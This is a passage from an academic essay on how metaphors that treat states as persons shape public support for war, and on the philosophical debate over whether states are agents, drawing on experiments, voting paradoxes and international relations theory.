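| Roosevelt and the United States | 21 | 20 |
| Churchill and Britain | 13 | 24 |
| Roosevelt and Britain | 2 | 5 |
| Churchill and the United States | 6 | 1 |

In the first experiment, 81 per cent of students chose a leader and that leader's own country, and in the second, 88 per cent did. About half would have done so in each experiment if they had chosen the leader and the country independently. The histories also influenced the answers, but the two that paired a leader with the other country did not produce the combination they were designed for. Students most often kept the emphasised leader and chose his own country instead, answering Roosevelt and the United States after the history that emphasised Roosevelt and Britain, and Churchill and Britain after the one that emphasised Churchill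 and the United States.

Spellman and Holyoak explained this with a computer model of analogy. The program creates a unit for every possible match, such as "Kuwait is Poland" or "Kuwait is Austria". Matches that fit together strengthen each other, while rival matches for the same country weaken each other. The program starts with a bias towards "Saddam is Hitler" and updates the units until they stop changing. For each of the four histories, the winning matches were among the students' two most common answers. This agreement is less impressive because Spellman and Holyoak had to write the program's descriptions of both wars themselves, and they called them rough approximations of what students knew.

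The experiments are good evidence for one step in Lakoff's account. People prefer a consistent set of roles, so someone who decides who the villain is has largely decided who everyone else is. The students also treated a leader and his country as a pair, which would help explain why one man's name can so easily stand for a state.

The instructions asked students for the matches that a believer in the comparison would make, whatever they thought of it themselves, so their answers aren't evidence that the comparison persuaded anyone. Spellman and Holyoak write that it would hardly be an exaggeration to say the United States went to war over an analogy, but they didn't measure whether accepting the analogy made people more willing to fight. The first group also rated statements about the crisis, but the article doesn't report those ratings. Of the 122 students, 39 couldn't or wouldn't give a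 match for Bush, although the newspapers had been full of the subject for months.

### What presidents' speeches can show

Other researchers have studied only texts. Rohrer (1995), in *The Metaphorical Logic of (Political) Rape*, examined Bush's public papers from August 1990 to January 1991. Bush insisted that "the rape of Kuwait" was literal, which would mean it described what soldiers did to people. But Rohrer argues that Bush drew his inferences from a system of metaphors, and that accepting those metaphors led to the war. Bush's papers can show which inferences he offered the public, but not how many people accepted them or would have opposed the war if he had spoken differently.

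In *Metaphorical Enhancements of the Us/Them Asymmetry in War Speeches of American Presidents*, Chmielewska (2024) studied speeches from 1917 to 1972 and found Lakoff's fairy tale in speeches on both world wars and in two on Vietnam, from 1961 and 1965. Esra Sandikcioglu had argued that news coverage of the Gulf War contrasted civilised Americans with barbarous Iraqis because of Western prejudice about the East. Chmielewska points out that Woodrow Wilson had already cast the Germans as the barbarians in 1917, so the contrast can't depend only on such prejudice.

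Chmielewska's claims about audiences are harder to accept. On 8 December 1941, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Franklin Roosevelt spoke of "American lives" but of "the Japanese Government" and "the Empire of Japan". According to Chmielewska, this hid Japanese civilians and made it easier to convince Americans to attack them. Yet Wilson had also named a government as the enemy, and he did it to spare the people, telling Congress that the United States would fight "not in enmity towards a people" but against an irresponsible government. Naming the government may therefore hide civilians or set them apart, and an analyst can't tell from the words alone which effect they had on listeners. There is also a simpler explanation for the support Roosevelt got, including in Congress, where only one member voted against war. Japan had just killed more than 2,000 Americans.

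Wilson's speech also poses a problem for the wider charge against personification, because he asked Americans to go to war with Germany while telling them to distinguish the German government from the German people.

Research on persuasion should also look at cases where it failed, such as the war in Vietnam. Chmielewska finds the same fairy tale in Lyndon Johnson's speech of April 1965, with North Vietnam and China as villains and South Vietnam as the victim, but the war became much less popular over the next three years. She also counts John F. Kennedy's speech of May 1961 as a fairy tale, although she says that he named no villain and hardly mentioned the victims. If a speech can lack two of the three main characters and still count as a fairy tale, it is hard to see which presidential speech about a war would not count.

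*The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review with a sample of 109, compares research that analyzes texts with research that measures people's responses. It found that text analysts typically study metaphors that are more negative, more extreme, and more often taken from real life. They may therefore overestimate the power of metaphor by picking the most striking examples. But experimenters who test mild, invented examples may underestimate the effect of a president using a word like "rape".

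### The dispute over beasts and viruses

The best-known experiments on political metaphor are about crime. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on crime in an invented city. The report described crime to some readers as a beast preying on the city and to others as a virus infecting it. Those who read the beast version more often wanted to catch and jail criminals, while those who read the virus version more often wanted to find the causes and reform society. The gap was roughly 20 percentage points, and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when explaining their answer.

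Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers followed this up in 2014 with four experiments. They added a version of the report without either metaphor, to tell whether the beast metaphor made readers harsher or the virus metaphor made them milder. They found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with two new experiments and found the effect again. They argued that public opinion on crime had shifted in the meantime, so researchers needed to check again which answers people would give anyway. They may well be right. But if the effect depends on the choice of answers, it is a poor basis for claiming that a metaphor led a country to war.

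Pooled results also suggest that the usual effect is small. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined the existing experiments comparing metaphorical with literal messages and found an average correlation of about 0.07 between using a metaphor and attitudes. For an audience split evenly over a policy, that corresponds to 53.5 per cent support among readers of the metaphor and 46.5 per cent among readers of the literal version.

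Such averages may not apply to the story Bush told. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, distinguish changing individual words in a message from framing an issue through a whole metaphorical concept. Calling Iraq a "bully" once would be a change of wording, while telling the full rescue story would frame the war through a concept. Lakoff's argument is mainly about concepts, but earlier overviews, as Brugman and colleagues point out, mostly covered individual words.

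### Do people forget the population?

Critics of personification worry that people who talk about punishing a state will forget who suffers. The experiments in *Public support for economic sanctions* give some reason to doubt that they forget completely, because people were less likely to support sanctions that caused a lot of suffering among the target country's public.

Arı and Sonmez (2021), in *Human Rights Violations and Public Support for Sanctions*, separated harm to the population from harm to its leaders. In July 2020 they showed 1,009 people in Britain and 992 in the United States five pairs of imaginary countries that violated human rights. For each pair, participants chose which country they would rather their government sanctioned. The descriptions varied randomly in seven features, including the type of abuse, the economic harm to the leaders, the economic harm to the population,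 and how many citizens supported the abuse. This let Arı and Sonmez estimate how much each feature changed a country's chance of being chosen.

Participants preferred sanctions that hurt the leaders and spared the population. They became less concerned about the population when more of it supported the abuse, so they seem to have judged citizens partly by what those citizens approved of. Torture or forced child labour raised the chance of sanctions by 25 percentage points compared with restrictions on minority languages and religions. A large rise in food prices at home, compared with a small one, lowered the chance of sanctions by only 4 points.

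This shows that people can distinguish a country's leaders from its population when given information about both, but not that they do so unprompted. Every description in the experiment had one line on harm to the leaders and another on harm to the population, whereas a president arguing for war need not mention harm to the population. Participants also had to choose one of the two countries, so their answers don't show whether concern for civilians would have led them to reject sanctions altogether.

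### The size of the effect and the missing experiment

If general research on metaphor is a guide, reading a description of a state as a person once probably shifts opinion by a few percentage points at most. A government's actions seem to matter more, as the 25-point difference for torture and child labour suggests, although the comparison is rough because the experiments asked different questions. A few points can still matter when a vote is close, since senators pay attention to polls, and in January 1991 the Senate authorised the use of force against Iraq by only 52 votes to 47. Hearing the same story for months might have a larger effect than reading it once, or people might stop noticing it.

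This estimate is uncertain because it comes largely from experiments about other subjects. The experiments on leaders are closer to this question, but they don't isolate the state-as-person metaphor. To do that, researchers could describe the same invasion differently to four groups of people. The first description would name the country plainly ("Iraq invaded Kuwait"), the second would give it a character (a bully attacking a weaker neighbour), the third would present its ruler as the invader, and the fourth would say that officials sent conscripts across a border. All four would give the same facts, including how many civilians were likely to die in a war to reverse the invasion.

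Such an experiment would need about 800 people for each wording, or 3,200 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a seven-point difference between two wordings by the usual statistical standard. Researchers should ask participants whether they would support the war, how many civilians they expect it to kill, and who those civilians are. The last two questions are needed because Lakoff claims that the metaphor hides these people, and a reader could overlook them without becoming any more likely to support the war.

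## Is a state anything more than the individuals who act in its name?

Lakoff objected that talk of states hides the conscripts and civilians inside them. Some social scientists go further and claim that a state is nothing more than such people and what they do. If they are right, a historian who knew what everyone in Baghdad believed, wanted and did in July 1990 would learn nothing more by asking what Iraq wanted.

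### Weber's rule

This position is a form of methodological individualism, the view that explanations of social events must ultimately rest on the beliefs, aims and actions of individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* (2005), Max Weber introduced it to the social sciences, mainly in the first chapter of *Economy and Society* (1922). Weber thought sociologists should explain what people do by working out what it means to them. Because he thought only individuals attach meaning to their actions, he concluded that for a sociologist no collective personality ever acts. In his view, a sociologist who writes about a state should mean a pattern in the actions of individual people.

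Weber accepted that lawyers could treat states as bearers of rights and duties. He also pointed out that judges, soldiers and taxpayers have an idea of the state, believe the state has authority over them, and behave accordingly. So the idea of the state can have enormous effects, but on his view only through the actions of individuals.

The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins developed the rule in the 1950s. He described explaining inflation by full employment as a half-way explanation. A rock-bottom explanation would derive the inflation from the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of the people who set prices and bargain over wages. By this standard, "Germany rearmed because it felt encircled" is half-way at best. Émile Durkheim had taught the opposite in 1895. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, he told sociologists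 to look for the cause of a social fact among earlier social facts, not in individual minds.

Individualists claim that society consists of individuals and that social facts must be explained in terms of individuals, but one can accept the first claim and reject the second. A 2012 post on the blog Understanding Society, *methodological individualism today*, finds only the first clearly plausible. A forest consists of trees, but to explain why a fire spread, a forester may need to know how densely the trees stood, and can find that out without examining any particular tree.

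How much the rule excludes also depends on what counts as a fact about an individual. *Methodological individualism* (Segal, 1998) gives the traditional definition, which is that social explanations must ultimately be expressible in terms of facts about individual human beings, not nations or classes. But "he is a conscript" is a fact about an individual, and nobody can be a conscript unless a state has drafted him. The sociologist Steven Lukes made this objection in 1968 about acts such as voting and cashing a cheque. Individualists can explain very little of politics without such descriptions, but using them brings institutions back into the explanation.

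Nathalie Bulle and Francesco Di Iorio, interviewing Lukes for *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism*, reply that the ban was never part of the tradition. They blame readers who forced Weber into the categories of logical positivism. They seem to be right about Weber, given what he wrote about people's ideas of the state. But under this milder individualism, the state can still be real, though it doesn't want things or make decisions.

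### Billiard balls and burning houses

In international relations, Arnold Wolfers took up the question in *The Actors in International Politics* (1959). He compared the usual picture of states to billiard balls, closed and solid units that affect one another only by colliding. He agreed with the individualists that a state's behaviour is just the combined behaviour of the people organised into it. But he didn't want scholars to study only individual minds. People act differently when they pursue what they take to be their nation's goals, and they can do so only with the nation's power behind them.

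Wolfers also suggested that individuals matter most when circumstances leave room for choice. If a house is on fire, nearly everyone inside will run for the exits, and an observer can explain the rush without examining each person's decision. If the house is merely too warm, one person may leave, another may open a window, and a third may not mind. A theory that ignores individuals should therefore explain a government's behavior well when the government faces an overwhelming threat and badly when it has room to choose.

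Hudson (2005), in *Foreign Policy Analysis*, writes that most theoretical work in IR still gives the impression that any decision-making unit can stand in for the state as a single rational actor. Critics call this "black-boxing" because the theorist looks at what goes into the state and what comes out but ignores what happens in between. Hudson's own field, foreign policy analysis, studies the people who make the decisions.

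Robert Gilpin used the language of state actors while denying that it was literally true. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he wrote that strictly speaking only individuals and coalitions of individuals have interests. Yet the same book explains great wars by supposing that a state will try to change the international system if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Three years later, he wrote that "the state does not really exist" in a reply to Richard Ashley, who had attacked realists for taking the state for granted. Gilpin's reason was that only individuals act, sometimes on one another's behalf or in the name of a group. But this is a poor reason for denying that the state exists, since the English language doesn't act either, and it exists.

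### A real structure that wants nothing

Wight (2009), in *Agency*, suggests why IR scholars have been slow to examine the idea that states act. If states are not agents, little separates international theory from ordinary political theory, and IR may have no reason to be a separate discipline. This concern doesn't show that states are agents.

In his article for the 2004 forum, Wight took a position between Gilpin's and Wendt's. He argued that the state is real but not a person. It is an ensemble of institutions and structures that gives people powers they would otherwise lack. For example, a tax inspector who can freeze a company's bank account on Friday cannot do so on Monday if she retires over the weekend. Her abilities and wishes haven't changed, so something besides her own characteristics must explain the difference. On Wight's view, though, the inspector, not the state, decided to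 freeze the account, and what we call the activity of the state is always the activity of particular people in particular social settings.

Wight has also complained that IR scholars can change who they treat as the agent within a single sentence. Braun (2019) defends them in *Rethinking agency in International Relations*, arguing that people outside universities also understand agency in various ways. That may well explain the variety, but it doesn't help a reader tell whether a minister or a state made a particular decision.

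Franke and Roos (2010), in *Actor, structure, process*, agree with Wight that states cannot be reduced to their members and have no intentions. They call states "structures of corporate practice" and hold that only human beings act. Unlike Wight, they deny that structures actively cause anything. In their view, an actor needs a body, the ability to reflect on itself, and an aptitude for abduction, Charles Sanders Peirce's term for forming a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling. Peirce thought no other form of reasoning could introduce a new idea.

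Abduction is the most interesting of these requirements. If officials can always come up with an idea that nobody had before, a scholar can't predict a country's next policy from its institutions. Franke and Roos think that treating the state as the actor makes politics look more settled than it is, because it replaces people who might have chosen differently with a structure. Requiring a body, however, excludes states by definition. A reader who suspects that a ministry can reflect on its mistakes will want to know why it would need a body to do that.

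Franke and Roos also accuse supporters of the as-if view of believing that only individuals act while relying on the explanatory power of theories in which states act. This seems unfair to the more careful supporters. A scholar can use a simplification she knows to be false without contradicting herself, provided she can say where it will fail.

### Five arguments against reduction

Wendt considers the philosopher Michael Bratman the most sophisticated defender of reduction. On Bratman's account, a group has an intention only if some or all of its members have it themselves and each knows that the others have it, knows that the others know, and so on. Two people intend to paint a house together if each intends that they paint it and both know this, without any third intention beyond theirs. Wendt collects five objections to extending this account to groups in general.

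The first objection is that the reduction is circular. To replace "France" with a set of people, we have to say which people, and the natural answer is the citizens of France. This is Lukes's point about conscripts again, and it supports Wight's claim that the state is a real structure. It does less to show that France wants anything. A historian can't explain why the ancient Greeks sacrificed oxen without mentioning Zeus, but it doesn't follow that Zeus wanted the oxen.

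The second is that a group can intend something none of its members intends. People may go along with a policy because someone forces them to, they want to avoid a quarrel, or a voting rule obliges them to.

Wendt's third objection borrows an idea from the philosophy of mind, that different brain states can produce the same mental state. He argues that the American intention to invade Iraq likewise did not depend much on which Americans held it, and that a state can keep its identity after all its members have been replaced. That is a good reason for historians not to list every official, but it doesn't show that the state itself has intentions. A queue outside a bakery can also survive a complete change of members, even though it has no intentions.

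Fourth, groups do things that no individual can do, such as imposing sanctions or fighting a war. Wendt calls this objection "arguably decisive", which seems too strong. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone, and we can explain this with only the two people, the piano and how they coordinated.

The last objection is that people can intend only what they can control, and no individual controls what a group does. Bratman answers that I can intend that we do something if I have good reason to expect you to do your part. By the same reasoning, a president who signs the order for an invasion can intend the invasion, since he expects his generals to obey. This is harder to say of a junior clerk in the defence ministry, but the invasion can happen without the clerk intending it.

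### Three ministers and a vote

A puzzle about voting provides the best support for the second objection. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found it in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Wendt cites, generalised it as the "discursive dilemma". Suppose three ministers must decide whether to attack a neighbouring country. They agree that they should attack only if three conditions hold, and each thinks a different one fails.

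| | The neighbour is about to attack | Our army would win quickly | No other power would step in | Should we attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign minister | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Defence minister | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Finance minister | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

The ministers would unanimously reject an attack if they voted on it directly. But if the rules make them vote on each of the three conditions for attacking and then act on the results, all three pass and the cabinet goes to war against every minister's judgement.

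The same result can occur with any number *n* of ministers and the same number of conditions, provided *n* is at least three. If each minister rejects a different condition, every condition passes by *n* − 1 votes to 1, but all *n* ministers oppose the attack. Milder versions are fairly common too. If each of three ministers tossed a coin to judge each of three conditions, there would be 512 equally likely combinations of answers. In 42 of them, or about 8 per cent, all the conditions would pass although most ministers opposed the attack. Real ministers don't decide at random, so this calculation only indicates that such cases aren't extremely rare.

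Nor can a cleverer voting rule remove the difficulty altogether. In 2002, Christian List and Pettit proved that on linked questions like these no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of opinions from each member;
- count the members equally;
- settle every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question;
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

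A cabinet has to give up at least one. It might let the prime minister decide, for example, or let its answers on some questions follow from its answers on others.

The dilemma proves that we can't always find out what a group will decide by asking its members what they think it should decide. Two cabinets whose members hold the same opinions about the war can act differently if they use different voting procedures. This is also a problem for Wendt's claim that a state's intentions "supervene" on those of its members, meaning that two states whose members had identical intentions would have identical intentions themselves. The ministers' intentions about the attack are the same under either procedure, but only one procedure leads to war. Wendt could repair the claim by counting the members' acceptance of a voting rule among their intentions, but an individualist can count it too. The three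 ministers' nine judgements, the voting rule, and their willingness to follow it are enough to explain why the cabinet attacked.

It is less clear that the cabinet has a mind. The ministers could post their nine answers to a clerk, who would count them and send the result to the army. Nobody would ever consider the three conditions together and decide in favour of war. Wendt would still say that the cabinet intends to attack. Wight, like Franke and Roos, prefers to treat results that nobody wanted as unintended consequences of what people do. That fits a traffic jam better than a war, because drivers never decide to cause a jam, while these ministers adopt a procedure for deciding on war, learn the result and give the order. A better reply for the individualist is that each minister thinks the war is a mistake but intends to carry out the result of the vote, whatever it is, as officials often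 do when they lose an argument.

One vote is also weak evidence of a settled belief. If the cabinet later relied on the belief that no other power would step in, for instance by leaving the state's other borders undefended, we would have more reason to say that the cabinet itself holds that belief.

Wendt thinks supervenience is enough for his purposes, but he favours a bolder view, that group intentions also shape those of individuals. To support it he cites research on thinking that is spread across several people. In Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on a US Navy ship, some sailors take bearings on landmarks, another writes them down, and another plots the ship's position, which none of them could have worked out alone. Wendt says states know how to fight wars in much the same way, since nobody in a modern army knows everything the job requires. He concludes that states have minds,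 if a mind is whatever processes information and has intentions. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because that definition doesn't require a mind to have experience or a single place where the information comes together.

Even so, Wendt thinks states depend on people. In his view, group intentions exist only as long as individuals sustain them, and he mentions the collapse of the Soviet Union as a case where people stopped doing so.

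### Would the success of state persons be a miracle?

Wendt also makes an argument that doesn't depend on how groups make decisions. Philosophers of science often say that the success of physics would be a miracle if atoms and other unobservable things did not exist. Wendt argues similarly that theories that treat states as persons work well, which would be a miracle if the idea of a state person didn't refer to something real. He adds that if the idea were only a fiction, scholars would by now have replaced it with a more precise one.

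In physics, extremely accurate predictions support the argument, but IR has no comparable record. From the 1980s onwards, Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of political forecasts from 284 experts. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. The experts could consider leaders and factions as well as states, so this isn't a clean test of treating states as persons, but it suggests that IR has much less success to explain than physics does. Predictions informed by personal knowledge of a leader can also fail. In late July 1990, days before Iraq invaded Kuwait, several Arab leaders who knew Saddam personally assured Bush that it would not.

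Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's model, the forecasting method with the best-known record, predicts a state's decisions from the leaders and factions within it. Analysts estimate which of them have a stake in a decision, what each wants, how much power each has and how much each cares. Stanley Feder, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, reported in 1995 that forecasts made with a version of the model had been right about 90 per cent of the time. We should treat that figure with some caution, because it comes from an agency that used the model and chose what to forecast. Although the result doesn't support strict individualism, since factions are groups, it does count against the idea that treating the whole state as one person works uniquely well.

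Wendt's claim that treating states as persons helps us make sense of world politics is also weaker than a claim that it predicts events accurately. It is easy to make sense of events afterwards. The analyst who scored a lost war at −20 for Iraq could change the score to −2 once Iraqi troops had crossed the border, and the model would then fit what happened.

People can often predict reliably what a state will do while knowing almost nothing about the individuals who will act for it. A traveller with a French visa expects to enter France next month, whoever is interior minister by then, and is nearly always right. Creditors lend to governments for thirty years. This is the kind of predictive success Wendt has in mind. These predictions seem to work because border guards and treasury officials follow rules, and their successors will follow most of the same ones. Wight's view of the state as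 a real but mindless structure explains this as well as Wendt's view of it as a person.

Theories based on fictions can succeed as well. In 1824 Sadi Carnot found the correct limit on the efficiency of heat engines while wrongly assuming that heat was a fluid that couldn't be created or destroyed. The economist Milton Friedman gave an example closer to the case of states. In 1953 he pointed out that one can predict where leaves will grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf tries to get as much sunlight as it can, given where its neighbours are. The prediction works, and it would be a miracle if nothing real explained its success. It works because plants grow in response to light, even though leaves don't want anything. The miracle argument can therefore establish that something real explains the success of talk of states, but it can't establish whether that thing is an intention.

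To close this gap, Wendt relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system really has beliefs and aims if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in great detail by attributing them to it. If Dennett is right, realists and as-if theorists have no further fact to disagree about, and states may meet his standard. But Dennett also applies this treatment to thermostats, so meeting it would not make states very similar to human beings.

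Foreign policy analysts have for decades offered a more precise idea that should have replaced the fiction that a state is a person. Other scholars and journalists may ignore it because it takes longer to state and requires facts about cabinet meetings that nobody can get until the archives open.

### The morning of 22 June 1941

In 2005 Lomas and Wendt argued about this question using the German invasion of the Soviet Union as an example. Lomas, who also objected to personifying states on moral grounds, stressed that many of the soldiers were coerced and that their motives differed. Wendt answered that one collective intention can explain what all these people did. He also held that a collective can have an intention that none of its members shares.

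Lomas is right about the soldiers. Most were conscripts, and military courts could have deserters shot. The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who studied German prisoners of war, concluded in 1948 that men had kept fighting mainly out of loyalty to the few comrades around them. The historian Omer Bartov later objected that casualties on the eastern front destroyed these small groups so quickly that Nazi ideology must explain much of the fighting. On either account, no single wish drove every soldier. One German soldier, a communist named Alfred Liskow, swam across the river Bug on the evening of 21 June to warn the Soviets that the attack would begin at dawn.

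The attack began at dawn anyway. Some three million German soldiers took part, and they started on the same morning, along a front of well over a thousand kilometres, because their orders followed from a common plan. No study of their private motives could explain that. Wendt's kind of explanation is the right one for why the invasion happened when and where it did, and the differences among the soldiers hardly matter to it, because the plan would have gone ahead with other men in their places. But to explain why a particular man advanced instead of deserting, or why the army did not break up after its heavy losses that winter, we have to ask about motives and coercion, as Lomas did.

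We also need to explain why there was a plan at all, and here there is a strong alternative to Wendt's collective intention. Hitler signed the directive for the invasion on 18 December 1940. He wanted the war and commanded an organisation that did what he ordered. Replacing him might have prevented the invasion, while replacing a hundred thousand soldiers would have changed very little. To explain the invasion, we need his intention, those of the officers who planned the campaign with him, and the structure that made millions of people obey. It isn't obvious that we also need an intention belonging to Germany.

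A better case for Wendt would be a government that went to war although its leading members doubted that it should. Japan came closer to this in the autumn of 1941. Several of the navy's leaders doubted that Japan could win a long war against the United States but were unwilling to say so plainly in front of the army. On 12 October the navy minister, Oikawa Koshirō, left the choice between war and further negotiation to the prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, who wanted to go on negotiating and resigned four days later. Some of the army's leaders did want to fight, so the case doesn't match the three ministers exactly, but it shows how a government can move towards a war that many of its leaders would have preferred to avoid. To explain why each of them kept quiet or gave way, a historian has to describe what the others expected of a navy minister or a prime minister, and so has to describe the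 Japanese state.

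## When does a group act enough like one agent to be treated as one?

Wendt's view raises the question of when we should treat states as persons, which he says he cannot answer. According to Davide Fiammenghi's *"Anarchy is what states make of it": true in a trivial sense; otherwise, wrong* (2018), Wendt had decided by 2015 that states are not persons, and now calls them quantum holograms. But the question remains for everyone else. A historian who thinks the state is only a structure may still want to write that Japan was trying to dominate Manchuria. She needs to know whether Japanese officials and officers acted together closely enough for that sentence to be a fair summary. In a 1989 conference paper, the political scientist Christopher Achen similarly asked when a state with bureaucratic politics can count as a unitary rational actor.

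### Three ministries that go round in a circle

Suppose three ministries have one vote each on how to deal with a hostile neighbour, and rank the options like this:

| | Army | Treasury | Foreign ministry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | War | Sanctions | Talks |
| Second choice | Sanctions | Talks | War |
| Third choice | Talks | War | Sanctions |

A state can lack the transitive preferences that a rational actor needs even when each of its ministries has them. Suppose a cabinet of three ministries decides by majority vote. The army and the foreign ministry prefer war to sanctions, the army and the treasury prefer sanctions to talks, and the treasury and the foreign ministry prefer talks to war. The majority preferences form a cycle, a possibility the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. No utility function can represent them, because war would have to score higher than sanctions,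 sanctions higher than talks, and talks higher than war.

The cabinet will still reach a decision. If it votes between two options and then between the winner and the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the policy. When the first vote is between sanctions and talks, the result is war. A foreign observer might conclude that the state wanted war, although two of the three ministries would have preferred talks.

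If each ministry picked its ranking at random, the majorities would form a circle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 5.6 per cent. Circles should be rarer among real ministries if they see the choice in similar terms. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majorities can't form a circle if the options lie along a single line and every voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Here the line would run from mild to harsh, with sanctions in the middle. The foreign ministry breaks the pattern by ranking sanctions last, perhaps because it thinks they would anger the neighbour and settle nothing. If it ranked them second, sanctions would beat both alternatives. A cabinet can therefore disagree bitterly about how harsh to be and still have one ranking, provided its members all judge the options by how harsh they are.

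### Factions that add up to one aim

Sometimes the factions can disagree as much as they like and an outsider will see no sign of it. Suppose the policy is a number, such as military spending as a percentage of national income. The treasury wants 2, the foreign ministry 5 and the army 9. Each dislikes a policy in proportion to the square of its distance from the preferred point, and their influence on the outcome has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the government settles on the policy *x* that causes the least total dissatisfaction, it minimises

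*L*(*x*) = 0.5(*x* − 2)² + 0.3(*x* − 5)² + 0.2(*x* − 9)².

The minimum is at the weighted average of the preferred points, 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.3. Multiplying out the brackets and regrouping gives

*L*(*x*) = (*x* − 4.3)² + 7.21.

The 7.21 measures how far apart the factions are. It is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one the government picks. The government takes the option nearest 4.3 from any set, just as a single person who wanted 4.3 would. An analyst who saw only the government's choices couldn't tell that it had factions, and for most purposes she wouldn't need to know.

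All this holds only while the weights stay the same. If the treasury's weight falls to 0.2 and the army's rises to 0.5, the average becomes 6.4, and a government that would have chosen 3 over 6 now chooses 6. All three factions want what they wanted before, but the analyst would probably say that the state had changed its mind, perhaps because it had become frightened or ambitious. She could check which explanation is right by looking at issues that divide the army from the treasury but don't involve foreign threats, such as officers' pensions. If the army has gained influence, pensions should go up too.

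The weight each office carries can also differ from one policy to another. If the treasury dominates the budget while the army dominates promises to allies, the state may spend 4.3 per cent and make commitments that would cost 6.4 per cent. No single aim fits both policies, though each fits one on its own. People often call foreign policies of this kind "schizophrenic", which suggests a disordered mind, but the cause may be two offices with different jobs. *Revisiting state personhood and world politics* (Krickel-Choi 2023) reviews a book that starts from how common this description is.

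Averaging is also only one way to combine preferences, and perhaps not a common one. In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026), who study companies, say it is unclear what real decision process, if any, would average the members' utilities. They start from a group's decision rules. They use each member's utility function to work out how likely that member is to approve a project, combine these probabilities according to the rules, and then find the utility function that would make a single decision-maker behave as the group does.

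If two directors each independently have a 50 per cent chance of approving a project, a company that requires both to agree will approve it 25 per cent of the time. A company that lets either director approve it alone, an arrangement called polyarchy, will approve it 75 per cent of the time. A common formula converts a utility of *u* into an approval probability of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>). By this formula, each director has a utility of 0, or indifference, while the company has a utility of about −1.1 under the first rule and +1.1 under the second. Averaging the directors' utilities therefore gives the wrong utility for the company under both rules. More generally, Csaszar and Eklund find that unanimity makes an organisation more averse to risk, and polyarchy makes it more inclined to take risks.

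A divided organisation can therefore have usable preferences that aren't the average of its members' preferences, which helps anyone who wants to model it as one actor. Circular preferences remain a problem, though, because they appear when a group compares three options with one another, and these directors consider one project at a time.

The same reasoning suggests that a state will look cautious if war needs the consent of both a president and a parliament, and reckless if any of several commanders can start one. On 18 September 1931, officers of the Japanese army in Manchuria blew up a piece of railway track, blamed the Chinese, and began seizing the region without the approval of the cabinet in Tokyo. On 30 September the Council of the League of Nations took note of Japan's assurance that the troops would withdraw. On 8 October Japanese planes bombed the city of Jinzhou. The cabinet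 had probably made a promise it could not force the army to keep, but anyone who thought of Japan as one person had to conclude that it was lying.

### What List and Pettit require

*Group agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) asks whether companies, churches and states are genuine agents or collections of individuals that only seem unified. It defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has motivations to change them, and can process and act on both. One example is a small robot that moves around a table setting fallen cylinders upright. An agent must also be at least minimally rational, meaning that its beliefs mostly fit the evidence, its beliefs and aims mostly fit one another, and its actions mostly fit both. The robot may occasionally drop a cylinder, but if it pushed them around at random, we would have no reason to say it was trying to do anything.

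The government that always picks the policy nearest 4.3 does well by this standard. The cabinet whose majority preferences form a cycle fails because those preferences are inconsistent. Japan in 1931 also did badly, if we judge its aims by what its diplomats promised.

List and Pettit conclude that a group can be an agent despite the discursive dilemma, but its members have to do more than count votes on each question. In one procedure they discuss, the group votes on a question provisionally and then checks the result against what it has already decided. If the two conflict, the members choose which to give up. For example, a cabinet that has voted to cut taxes and stop borrowing may find a majority in favour of new aircraft carriers. Someone has to point out that it can't do all three, and the cabinet may then keep a policy that most ministers would have dropped if they had voted on it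 separately.

A group that does this regularly gives better evidence of agency than one that happens to be consistent. A dictatorship can be consistent because one man decides everything. Pettit calls realism about such groups redundant, because we could restate any claim about the group as a claim about individuals.

These conditions require little of a group's internal workings, because anything that functions as a belief counts as one. They can justify explaining a state's actions by its aims, but they can't justify calling it anxious or humiliated, as some IR scholars want to do.

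### Anxious states and Chinese nationalism

Ontological security is a person's confidence in who they are and in the continuity of their own life. In Kinnvall and Mitzen's *Anxiety, fear, and ontological security in world politics* (2020), the idea concerns how people manage anxiety while forming a self. International relations scholars, drawing especially on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, have turned it into a need for consistent beliefs and a continuous biography, and many of them attribute this need to states. Mitzen argued in a 2006 article that a state may cling to a long conflict because the familiar routines of rivalry sustain its sense of who it is. If so, removing the material causes of a conflict might not end it.

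Alanna Krolikowski objects to this step from individuals to states in *State Personhood in Ontological Security Theories of International Relations and Chinese Nationalism* (2008). She observes that theorists widely admit the step is a problem but take it anyway. They often use the as-if view and argue, in the style of Milton Friedman, that it generates hypotheses that the evidence supports. The problem matters for other theories too, because explaining how states learn, become socialised or yield to persuasion also requires an account of what a collective actor is.

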